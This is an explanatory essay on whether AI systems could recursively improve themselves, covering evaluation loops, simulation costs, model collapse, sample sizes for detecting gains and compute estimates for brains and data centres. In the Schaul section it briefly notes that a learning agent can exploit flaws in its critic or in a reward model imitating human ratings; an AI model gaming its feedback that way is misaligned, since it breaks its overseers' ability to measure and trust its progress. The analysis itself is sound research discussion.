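# Simulating the real world so that an AI can improve itself: feasibility and computing cost

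## What is the argument about self-improvement, testing and simulation?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. People have discussed the idea for more than sixty years, mostly because progress in AI might speed up sharply and stop depending on human effort if each generation of machines designs a better one. One line of argument holds that this cannot happen inside computers alone. An AI that redesigns itself has to find out which changes are improvements, and according to this argument it must do so either in the real world, which is slow, or in a simulation of the real world, which takes a lot of computing power.

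The statistician Irving John Good (1962) gave an early sketch of the process. He supposed that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then many times the money would probably buy that of a baby, and a small percentage more would buy that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's better-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many later writers date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

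The present name came later, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved it for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve. A chess program that gets better at chess does not qualify, because it has not become any better at writing chess programs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the version that most people in the industry now have in mind, in which AI systems do AI research, use the results to train smarter models, and hand the research over to those models.

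Good's argument passes quickly over testing. Designing a machine may well be an intellectual activity, but finding out whether the design works may not be, or not entirely. A small present-day hint of this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its codebase in May 2026, and that reviewing all this code has become a bottleneck.

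### Propose, test, keep

In this kind of self-improvement, the system proposes a change to itself, tests the changed version, and keeps the change if it helps. It then starts again from the new version.

The argument depends mainly on its middle step, testing. A system can always alter itself, but *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that an alteration may be useful, neutral or destructive. An evaluator has to separate the useful alterations from the rest. The evaluator is whatever determines that one version of an AI did better than another, such as a test, a proof checker, a customer or an experiment.

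Mathematical proof is the strictest evaluator anyone has proposed. *Goedel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite will be useful by the formal standard its designers gave it. There are well-known limits on what any formal system can prove, but they did not worry Schmidhuber, who argued that humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. That seems too quick, since humans can still try something out when they cannot prove that it works.

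Working systems rely on testing. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the requirement for proof, which it calls impractical, with experimental evidence. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model together with a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of all the agents discovered so far. The parent adds a new feature to its own code, which makes a new agent, and the new agent is then scored on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), this raised the share of problems solved from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a collection of repair jobs from real software projects. A similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, went from 17% to 53% on a different part. Another, AIDE², keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

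These are real gains, but they come from a domain where testing is easy, because a computer can run a piece of code and check whether it works. A higher score is good evidence that an AI has become better at repairing software, but much weaker evidence that it has become better at designing drugs or running a company. Those abilities have to be tested either in the real world or in a program that simulates it.

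### Simulators and the cost of computing

A simulator is a program that computes how some part of the world would respond to an action. Its fidelity is how closely its predictions match what the real system would do. Fidelity depends on what is being predicted. For example, a simulator of a bridge may predict well how it bends under traffic but be useless for predicting rust.

Whether a simulator is affordable depends on how many arithmetic operations it requires. A single operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, is called a FLOP ("floating-point operation"), and the total work is counted in FLOP. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

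Estimates in this field are rough and differ by enormous factors, so people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. If a machine finishes a calculation in one second, six orders of magnitude more work would take it about twelve days, and nine would take it about 32 years. An estimate can often be wrong by one order of magnitude without changing the conclusion, but a gap of ten or fifteen can be large enough to decide it.

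### "What if" trials at machine speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) expressed an early hope that simulation could carry machines past human ability. He wrote that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can model the world and run "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond the human past as humans are beyond the lower animals. He wrote that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within the next century.

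In Vinge's story, speed improves at each stage. He says little about accuracy, though a trial run in the mind is only as accurate as the mind's model of the world, and running an inaccurate model faster does not correct its errors. He did see that speed has limits, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also expected that writing the software for a thinking machine would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", which implies that at least the first such machine would come from trial and error.

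### Physics as a game: the exchange between King and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, attacked the hope in November 2023 in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He thought that chess had misled people. As a student he had helped to write a chess program that listed every possible four-move sequence, scored the positions at the end and worked backwards to the best move. More computing power and better algorithms always improve a program like that, because chess has simple fixed rules and both players see the whole board. Most important tasks lack these features. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light-bulb filament, and a company learns whether customers want a product by trying to sell it to them. Trial and error of this sort is slow and usually needs other people's help. (The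 technology writer Kevin Kelly has a word, "thinkism", for the belief that thought alone can replace it.)

Isaac King, a reader, replied in a long comment on Understanding AI that there is no sharp line between chess and the world. He argued that the world also follows relatively simple deterministic rules, the laws of physics, and differs from chess in having vastly more possible moves. But chess is already far too big to search completely. King put the number of options at about 35 per turn, so looking ten turns ahead means roughly 3 × 10^15 sequences. Chess programs win because they ignore most of these and judge positions by rules of thumb. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned its own rules of thumb by playing against itself. King also rejected the claim that hidden information makes planning impossible. A planner can assign probabilities to what it cannot see and choose the move with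 the best expected result, as programs for the video game StarCraft have to do.

Lee took King to be proposing that an AI could simulate the physical world and train on the results, as AlphaZero trained on its own games. In his reply, Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he granted that this works for some simple mechanical tasks. His main objection was that a simulation needs a starting position as well as rules, and in the real world that position isn't given. If China's leader wanted an AI to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan, the AI would have to know where the troops are, which weapons the other side has kept secret, what morale is like, and how the American public would react. It cannot deduce any of this from first principles, and China cannot stage practice invasions to collect the data.

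A second difficulty is deciding what to leave out. Every practical simulation simplifies, and choosing which details are safe to drop requires already knowing how the real thing behaves and fails. Lee gave driverless cars and rockets as examples, and concluded that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". Unlike chess, which is the same game on a digital board, a simulated war is a different problem from a real one, and probably an easier one.

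In the earlier discussion under Lee's first article on Understanding AI, one commenter called physical testing "just a handy shortcut" for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. Someone replied that only a physical test can show whether a simulation made the right simplifications. The commenter countered that past data can also show this, and that engineers build skyscrapers of entirely new design without first seeing prototypes collapse. That is a fair point, though the data came from a great many real buildings. In another reply, a commenter defending King conceded that it is hopeless to program the laws of physics into a computer and calculate a human being from them, but distinguished this from training a neural network on many experiments to predict the outcomes of others. Such a network is usually called a world model, a simulator learned from data instead of written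 by a programmer from known equations.

The two sides had moved closer by the end of the debate. Someone, apparently King, responded to Lee's second article on Understanding AI and accepted that even a superintelligent machine "will certainly still need external data" for its simulations. The two sides still disagreed about how much better than human simulations a machine's could become, and how much that would let the machine do. These are questions of degree, so quantitative evidence is relevant.

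### Four premises and a conclusion

The sceptical case comes out most clearly as four premises.

1. Improvement needs tests. A system cannot tell which changes to itself are improvements without trying them.
2. The tests come from reality or from a simulation of reality.
3. Reality is slow. Experiments, prototypes and customers take time that faster thinking does not shorten.
4. Simulating enough of the world to replace those tests costs far more computing than running the AI itself.

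The conclusion is that an AI cannot achieve runaway self-improvement inside a data centre. To test its changes, it must wait either for results from the real world or for a computer that can simulate the world, which would have to be far larger than the one it runs on.

Lee does not state the argument in this form, but his articles support the first three premises well enough. For the fourth, he says only that accurately simulating even one human brain is far beyond today's computers. This is not enough, because the premise compares two costs, and both could change.

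The sceptic's conclusion also depends on what "run away" means. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the "generation time", the time one round of the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, however large each improvement is. But if the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. A real-world test with a fixed minimum duration in every round would therefore rule out the most extreme kind of explosion. It would not rule out very fast growth, since Ord also describes growth that outpaces an exponential curve without ever becoming infinite.

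Each premise can be challenged. The first fails if proof can replace testing, as in Schmidhuber's design, or if an AI can keep improving in a closed loop, a learning process that receives no new information from outside. People who expect a "software-only" explosion, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* calls it, can answer the second premise by saying that an AI doing AI research tests a new training method by running it, which is a real experiment and needs no simulated world. Real-world testing may be less slow than the third premise requires if an AI can run many tests at once or, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Lee in an interview for Understanding AI, choose designs robust enough to need few tests. The fourth premise depends on what counts as "enough", since a simulator that leaves out most of the world's detail might need less computing power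 than the AI that learns from it.

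## Can an AI improve itself without feedback from outside?

If an AI could keep improving in a closed loop, with no new information from outside, it would need neither experiments nor a simulated world, and the sceptic's argument would fail. Closed loops work very well in some fields. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess without seeing any human games. But chess is unusual because a computer can represent everything that determines who wins.

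### Three conditions for a closed loop

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) of Google DeepMind describes what such a loop would need. He imagines a learning agent in a sealed system. An outside observer measures the agent's performance but cannot send the results back in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a score or an automatic critic, which Schaul calls a proxy. He argues that the agent can master any ability the observer cares about if it has good enough feedback, coverage and scale.

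The proxy that provides feedback must reward what the observer wants, and keep doing so as the agent changes. A badly designed critic may work at first but fail once the agent is good enough to exploit its flaws. More learning does not fix this, because the agent learns from the feedback and has no way to correct it.

Coverage is necessary because the agent generates its own data. It has to keep exploring everything the observer might test, and good feedback does not guarantee that it will. Even a critic that always ranks the better of two answers higher does not help if the agent never produces the better answer.

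Scale means having enough memory and computing power. Schaul sets it aside, arguing that shortages of computing power may be temporary. The sceptic would not accept this, since the fourth premise is about the cost of computing.

Schaul thinks that an AI that learned by talking to itself could in principle go far beyond its starting knowledge, like a circle of philosophers who debate undisturbed for thousands of years. Such a circle might produce excellent mathematics, but it seems less likely to make discoveries that require observation, such as the existence of bacteria. Schaul also says that no current way of training language models provides good enough feedback. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but it is a poor measure of usefulness and provides no feedback beyond that text. Human ratings measure what people want, but they come from outside, so the AI is no longer improving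 on its own. A second model that imitates those ratings can provide feedback without outside input, but the AI can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

He proposes that the AI play many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule, while a critic judges only which games are worth playing. That job is easier, and the critic can do it after the games are over. The critic still needs a standard for what is worthwhile, and in a sealed system that standard is another proxy.

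Some evidence suggests that language models are poor at giving themselves feedback. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments in which models criticised and revised their own answers. The gains levelled off after a few rounds. In one set of tests, models without access to the right answers could not reliably fix their own reasoning, and often made it worse. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used much weaker models than today's, so the results are better evidence of a difficulty than of a permanent limit.

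### What calculation can add to stored data

A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, puts a ceiling on what a closed loop can learn about the world. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data that an AI has stored, and Z whatever the AI calculates from the data. Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, no calculation on stored data can add information about the world to them.

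Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a company's trial records justify at most 90% confidence in either answer. The records then contain about 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works, and settling the question takes one bit. However long an AI studies the records, it will still be wrong at least 10% of the time on average.

But most learners are far below this ceiling, and computing can bring them closer to it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* gives the example of a list of zeros that contains a single one at an unknown position. If the list has 1,024 entries, finding the position provides 10 bits of information. A program that has time to inspect only half the entries gets 5.5 bits on average, and it can get the rest by computing for longer on the same list.

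The paper also reports a test with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of zeros and ones. The programs saw the first 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network that learned only to predict the next digit got 54% right, hardly better than guessing. A program that searched through possible rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the same 16 digits got 75%. It had no extra observations, but it did have an advantage because the researchers had drawn the hidden rules from the 11,250 rules it searched.

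*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) includes a related result by Mahoney. If a program repeatedly rewrites itself, the shortest description of version n grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because anyone with the original program and the number n can run the program to recover version n. A million rewrites therefore add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. That seems too pessimistic, because the length of a description measures a program's information, not its skill. A chess program that taught itself to beat everyone also has a short description, namely the untrained program and the number of steps to run it for.

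### Models trained on their own output

The simplest closed loop trains each new model to imitate the output of the one before. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* explains why this goes nowhere. Let Q be the old model's probabilities for every possible output, and R the new model's. The average training loss, which the new model tries to minimise, is

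H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) depends only on the old model, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. D is never negative, and it is zero only when R equals Q. So the best possible student is an exact copy of its teacher.

Real copies are inexact, because each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output. In the paper's simplified version, every generation loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity, where N is the sample size. With 1,000 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 693 generations. Rare outputs disappear first, since an output with a probability of one in a million will probably be missing from a sample of 1,000, and no later generation can then bring it back.

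Researchers call this degeneration model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained the model on real text, had it generate the same amount of artificial text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

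The experiment without original text was a harsh test, since developers don't normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors rose from one generation to the next when each generation's output replaced the previous data. When the output was instead added to all the earlier data, including the original stories, errors stayed level or fell.

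They also proved a version of this for linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i², so the total stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. If each generation instead trains on more and more data that all comes from the latest model, the added errors shrink only as 1/i and the total grows slowly without limit. Accumulation worked less well on images of faces, where errors still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

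Later papers disagree about whether adding real data fully prevents collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that fresh real data in every round prevents it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse can persist even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on the accumulated real and synthetic data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. There is less dispute about purely synthetic data, for which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable.

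This dispute has limited bearing on self-improvement, because even on the optimistic reading, the old data only stop the models from getting worse. But these basic experiments have no evaluator that selects the better outputs, so they cannot rule out improvement in a loop that has one.

The 48 hidden rules also show what an outside evaluator adds. Each loop began with eight true digits and ran for 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the program added its own prediction to its evidence in every round and finished at 54% accuracy, about where it had started. When the program instead received one true digit per round from a random position, it reached 99%. Every loop perfectly fitted the evidence it had accepted, so nothing inside the closed loop showed that its accuracy was not improving.

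The experiment's design nearly guarantees this outcome, because picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits of information and the closed loop never had more than eight. But the experiment shows that an AI's agreement with itself is a poor sign of progress.

An AI could rely less and less on outside correction and still remove its original error, judging by a simple mixture model in the same paper. In that model, the error shrinks towards zero if real data makes up 1/2 of the first update, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, because the sum of these shares grows without limit. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum stays finite and half the error remains for ever.

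### Games, proofs and programs

AlphaZero also learns from its own output, yet it improves. It starts with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. In each position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program then looks further ahead along the most promising moves and usually finds a better one than the network first suggested. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself this way, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the final result. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

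The network in this loop does more than imitate itself, for two reasons. It copies the search, which plays better than the network alone, and the rules decide who won, regardless of the network's evaluation of the position. Self-play also meets Schaul's conditions, because the feedback is exactly what the observer cares about, the opponent keeps getting stronger and so presents new problems, and the rules take very little computation.

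The data processing inequality does not prevent a computer from getting better at chess through self-play. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so the computer has all the information it needs and only has to work out the consequences. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* does not count self-play as a closed system, because the rules stay fixed while the player changes. This is mostly a difference in terminology, since the rules are there from the beginning and no new information comes in.

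Mathematics works in a similar way. Schaul imagines a sealed system that contains an agent, a list of unproved statements and a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The agent earns a point for each new proof that passes, so it needs no feedback from outside. It can also invent intermediate results and store them. Over time it might build up enough of these to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers.

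Programming also belongs here when a full specification defines precisely what the program must do for every input. An AI can rewrite a sorting program, check that it still sorts correctly and time it. Specifications for ordinary software are rarely this complete, and a program may meet every written requirement but still frustrate its users.

In medicine and business, nobody knows all the rules. A company can simulate customers who respond to prices, and an AI can become better than anyone at selling to them, but part of its skill will come from exploiting the ways they differ from real customers. Simulated patients also differ from real ones. They are calculated from stored data, so they may help an AI draw conclusions from what doctors have measured, but they cannot contain facts about the body that no measurement has captured.

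The goal is also less definite in these fields. The rules of chess define winning, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar disease may have to work out what to measure and build the instrument to measure it. General intelligence is even harder to score. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and notes that nobody knows how an AI could test for intelligence above its own level. This last problem applies to work that only an expert can judge, but not to work such as formal proofs, which a proof checker can verify even if it could never have found them.

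These differences also exist within fields. An AI could practise drawing up a hospital's staff rota in a closed loop because the rules are known, but it would need feedback from outside to learn whether patients recover.

### How much can a machine infer from very little data?

If most learners are far below the ceiling, a much cleverer one might need hardly any data. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in his May 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, set in a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and after about seven weeks people have received a single picture of 4,194,304 bits. Another picture follows every ten years, and between pictures scientists work out much of the physics of the universe shown in them. By the time the senders try to teach humans the word for "rock", humanity is far ahead of the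 senders.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He accepts that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Still, twenty bits are enough to single out one possibility among a million, and a webcam picture contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

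In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames, perhaps including that solid objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. It would soon learn much less from each new frame, because frame 2,001 of a falling apple is mostly predictable from the first 2,000.

More importantly, the frames hold almost no evidence about gravity as a force between masses. Two apples fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a force, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The webcam footage would look the same if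 the room were inside an accelerating spaceship. The evidence that favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's was even harder to get, and included a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that took astronomers centuries of observation to establish.

titotal had also played a trick. The post included a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invited readers to consider how a machine might deduce relativity from them. Both were computer graphics, made by software that contained no theory of gravity of either kind.

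The two writers are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky said that the machine would think of the theory, while titotal mostly argues that it would have no good reason to believe it. Self-improvement depends on having good reason to believe an idea, since an engineer with a thousand ideas still has to find out which of them work. The two writers hardly disagree on the underlying principles. Yudkowsky notes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and titotal expects that an AI given the same experiments would have found the laws of physics far faster than people did.

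So a cleverer machine should need fewer experiments, partly because it can choose better ones. In the small example of the 48 hidden rules, the program found the true rule after about five rounds on average when it selected the digit on which its leading candidate rules disagreed most, compared with just over seven when the digits came at random. A real AI would also start with most of what humanity has written down, rather than three frames of video. That would help greatly where people have already done the relevant experiments, but much less with a drug that nobody has ever taken.

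### How many tests does it take to notice a gain?

Even with a perfect evaluator, one test is seldom enough, because luck affects the result. Suppose the old version of an AI succeeds at a share p of its tasks and the new version at a share p + d, and each attempts n tasks chosen at random. The difference between their measured success rates then has a typical random error, or standard error, of about √(2p(1−p)/n).

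A common convention is to choose n so that the true gain d is 2.8 times this error. A worthless change then passes as an improvement about one time in 40, and a real gain of size d shows up four times in five. Setting d = 2.8√(2p(1−p)/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16p(1−p)/d²

Telling a success rate of 50% from one of 52% takes about 10,000 tests of each version, since p is 0.5 and d is 0.02. The numbers of tests needed to detect other gains from a starting point of 50% are as follows.

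| Gain in success rate | Tests of each version |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 100 |
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 2 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 40,000 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of tests needed to detect it. Large gains are therefore easy to detect, and about 40 tests of the first and last versions would reveal the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole climb from 20% to 50%. Small gains take many more tests to confirm, and they may be most of what remains once a system has made the obvious improvements. Mistakes also add up, since a loop that tries 1,000 worthless changes will adopt about 25 of them.

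Testers can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out, by recording how well each task went instead of just whether it succeeded, or by stopping early when the answer is clear. How hard the remaining tests are to run depends on what each one involves. 1,000 computers can run 20,000 one-minute programming problems in 20 minutes. But if doctors must follow each patient for a year, the trial needs 20,000 patients and takes at least a year. A firm with only 500 customers cannot reliably detect a two-point gain. With 250 customers in each group, it could expect to notice only improvements of nearly 13 points or more.

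## How much computing does the AI itself need?

According to the sceptic's fourth premise, simulating enough of the world would take far more computing than running the AI itself. Checking this requires a figure for the AI's computing needs, which depend heavily on whether it is running or still in training.

### Running and training

Training, which produces the AI model, takes a fixed total of FLOP. Running the finished model takes a certain number of FLOP/s for as long as it is in use.

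Language models show how the two costs are related. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, it performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it writes. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, this gives

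running cost ≈ 2N FLOP per token

training cost ≈ 6ND FLOP in total

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, trains on 10 trillion tokens and then writes 100 tokens per second. Running one copy takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Training the model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as one copy would use in 9,500 years of continuous writing. A group of computers that finished the training in 100 days could then run about 35,000 copies at once.

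Other kinds of AI also take far more computing to train than to run once. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*).

A simulator can therefore look ruinous by one standard and cheap by the other. Imagine a one-hour simulated test that costs a million times as much as running the language model above for an hour. One such test would add only about 1% to the cost of training the model. But 10,000 of them, the number needed to detect a two-point gain, would cost about 120 times as much as the training. A full account of self-improvement would also include the trial runs that come before the final one. These took most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing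 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI.)

### What the human brain suggests

Nobody knows how little computing human-level thought requires, but the brain offers evidence about how much is enough. Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for a study of this question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. The true minimum could be much lower, just as, in his analogy, a bridge might need fewer bricks than an old one contains.

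Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), describes four ways to estimate this. The one he trusts most adds up the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron sends 0.1 to 1 electrical pulses per second, 10^13 to 10^15 pulses cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each pulse's effect, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron fires takes a similar amount, and he thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range.

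Another method starts with the computing needed to partly imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. An image classifier that labels ten pictures per second, about as many as a person can recognise, uses roughly 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then has to guess what share of the brain recognises pictures and how much more computing the classifier would need to do it as well as a person. He calls these guesses "very made-up". The remaining methods are based on the brain's energy supply and how fast it moves information.

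| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina, simple model | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from the retina, neural-network model | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Speed of communication | 10^14 or less in one estimate, 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 in another |
| Energy supply | about 7 × 10^21, as a rough ceiling |

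The estimates disagree mainly because nobody knows which biological details matter. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Estimates based on neural networks that predict how its cells fire are 10^13 to 10^14, at least four orders of magnitude higher. One very detailed model of a single neuron could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Experts also disagree about whether evidence is needed to add biological detail to a model or to leave it out.

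When Carlsmith wrote, there was little evidence to settle this. Biologists had mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, by 1986, but nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. The usual middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is therefore best treated as a convention that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

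A computer also needs enough memory and must move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

### The largest training runs and data centres

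Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2026 it still listed this as the largest known training run. One brain-equivalent at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years to do that much arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. A model on that trend a year after Grok 4 would take about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But individual models can be far from the trend. Developers have put much of their effort into post-training, which teaches a model to reason and follow instructions after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI argued that post-training could not keep growing so fast, and that GPT-6 would probably need much more training computing than GPT-5.

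No firm public figure exists for the computing used to train the closed models of 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A rough guess is that the run took about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 100,000 chips each ran for 100 days at a third of the top speed of an H100, a common Nvidia chip. Faster chips or a longer run could easily bring the total above 10^27.

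Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by using more chips, and data centres are expanding quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s.

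*Largest AI Data Center* counts one H100 as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s when calculating with 8-bit numbers. On that basis, Colossus 2 can reach about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 can reach about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s in total. These are top speeds, and real programs run more slowly because chips spend time waiting for data.

### From one brain to a superintelligence

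No comparable estimate exists for a superintelligence of the kind Good imagined. Nobody has built one, and nobody has a formula that converts FLOP/s into intelligence. A superintelligence might need less computing than a brain if it used much better algorithms, or vastly more if great ability depends on great size. It is still possible to work out what some plausible versions would need, by starting with one brain-equivalent and multiplying:

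R = 10^15 × s × n × k

Here R is the computing required, in FLOP/s, s is how many times faster than a person the AI thinks, n is the number of copies, and k is how many times more computing each copy needs for the same amount of thinking.

| System | Speed (s) | Copies (n) | Size (k) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human-level AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| One fast AI | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 10^18 |
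| A million AIs at human speed | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10^21 |
| A thousand fast AIs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10^21 |
| A thousand fast and much larger AIs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10^24 |

Two of these are useful reference cases to compare with simulators. One brain-equivalent, at 10^15 FLOP/s, could match a single expert. A million brain-equivalents, at 10^21 FLOP/s, could do the work of a large research community, or of a smaller one that thinks very fast. If Carlsmith's range is right, either computing figure could be about a hundred times too high or too low.

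Systems with the same FLOP/s can differ in what they achieve. A million AIs at human speed can read a million papers at once, but if each step of a proof depends on the one before, they cannot finish it any sooner than one of them could. A thousand faster AIs could finish it sooner. Speed is also harder to increase than the number of AIs, because adding chips does not speed up calculations that have to happen in sequence.

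Colossus 2 nominally has three times the computing power of the larger reference case. That is enough for 3 million brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, 300 million at 10^13, or 30,000 at 10^17. Since it does not do the work of 3 million human experts, either the brain needs more computing than the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s or, more likely, today's software uses computing much less efficiently than the brain does.

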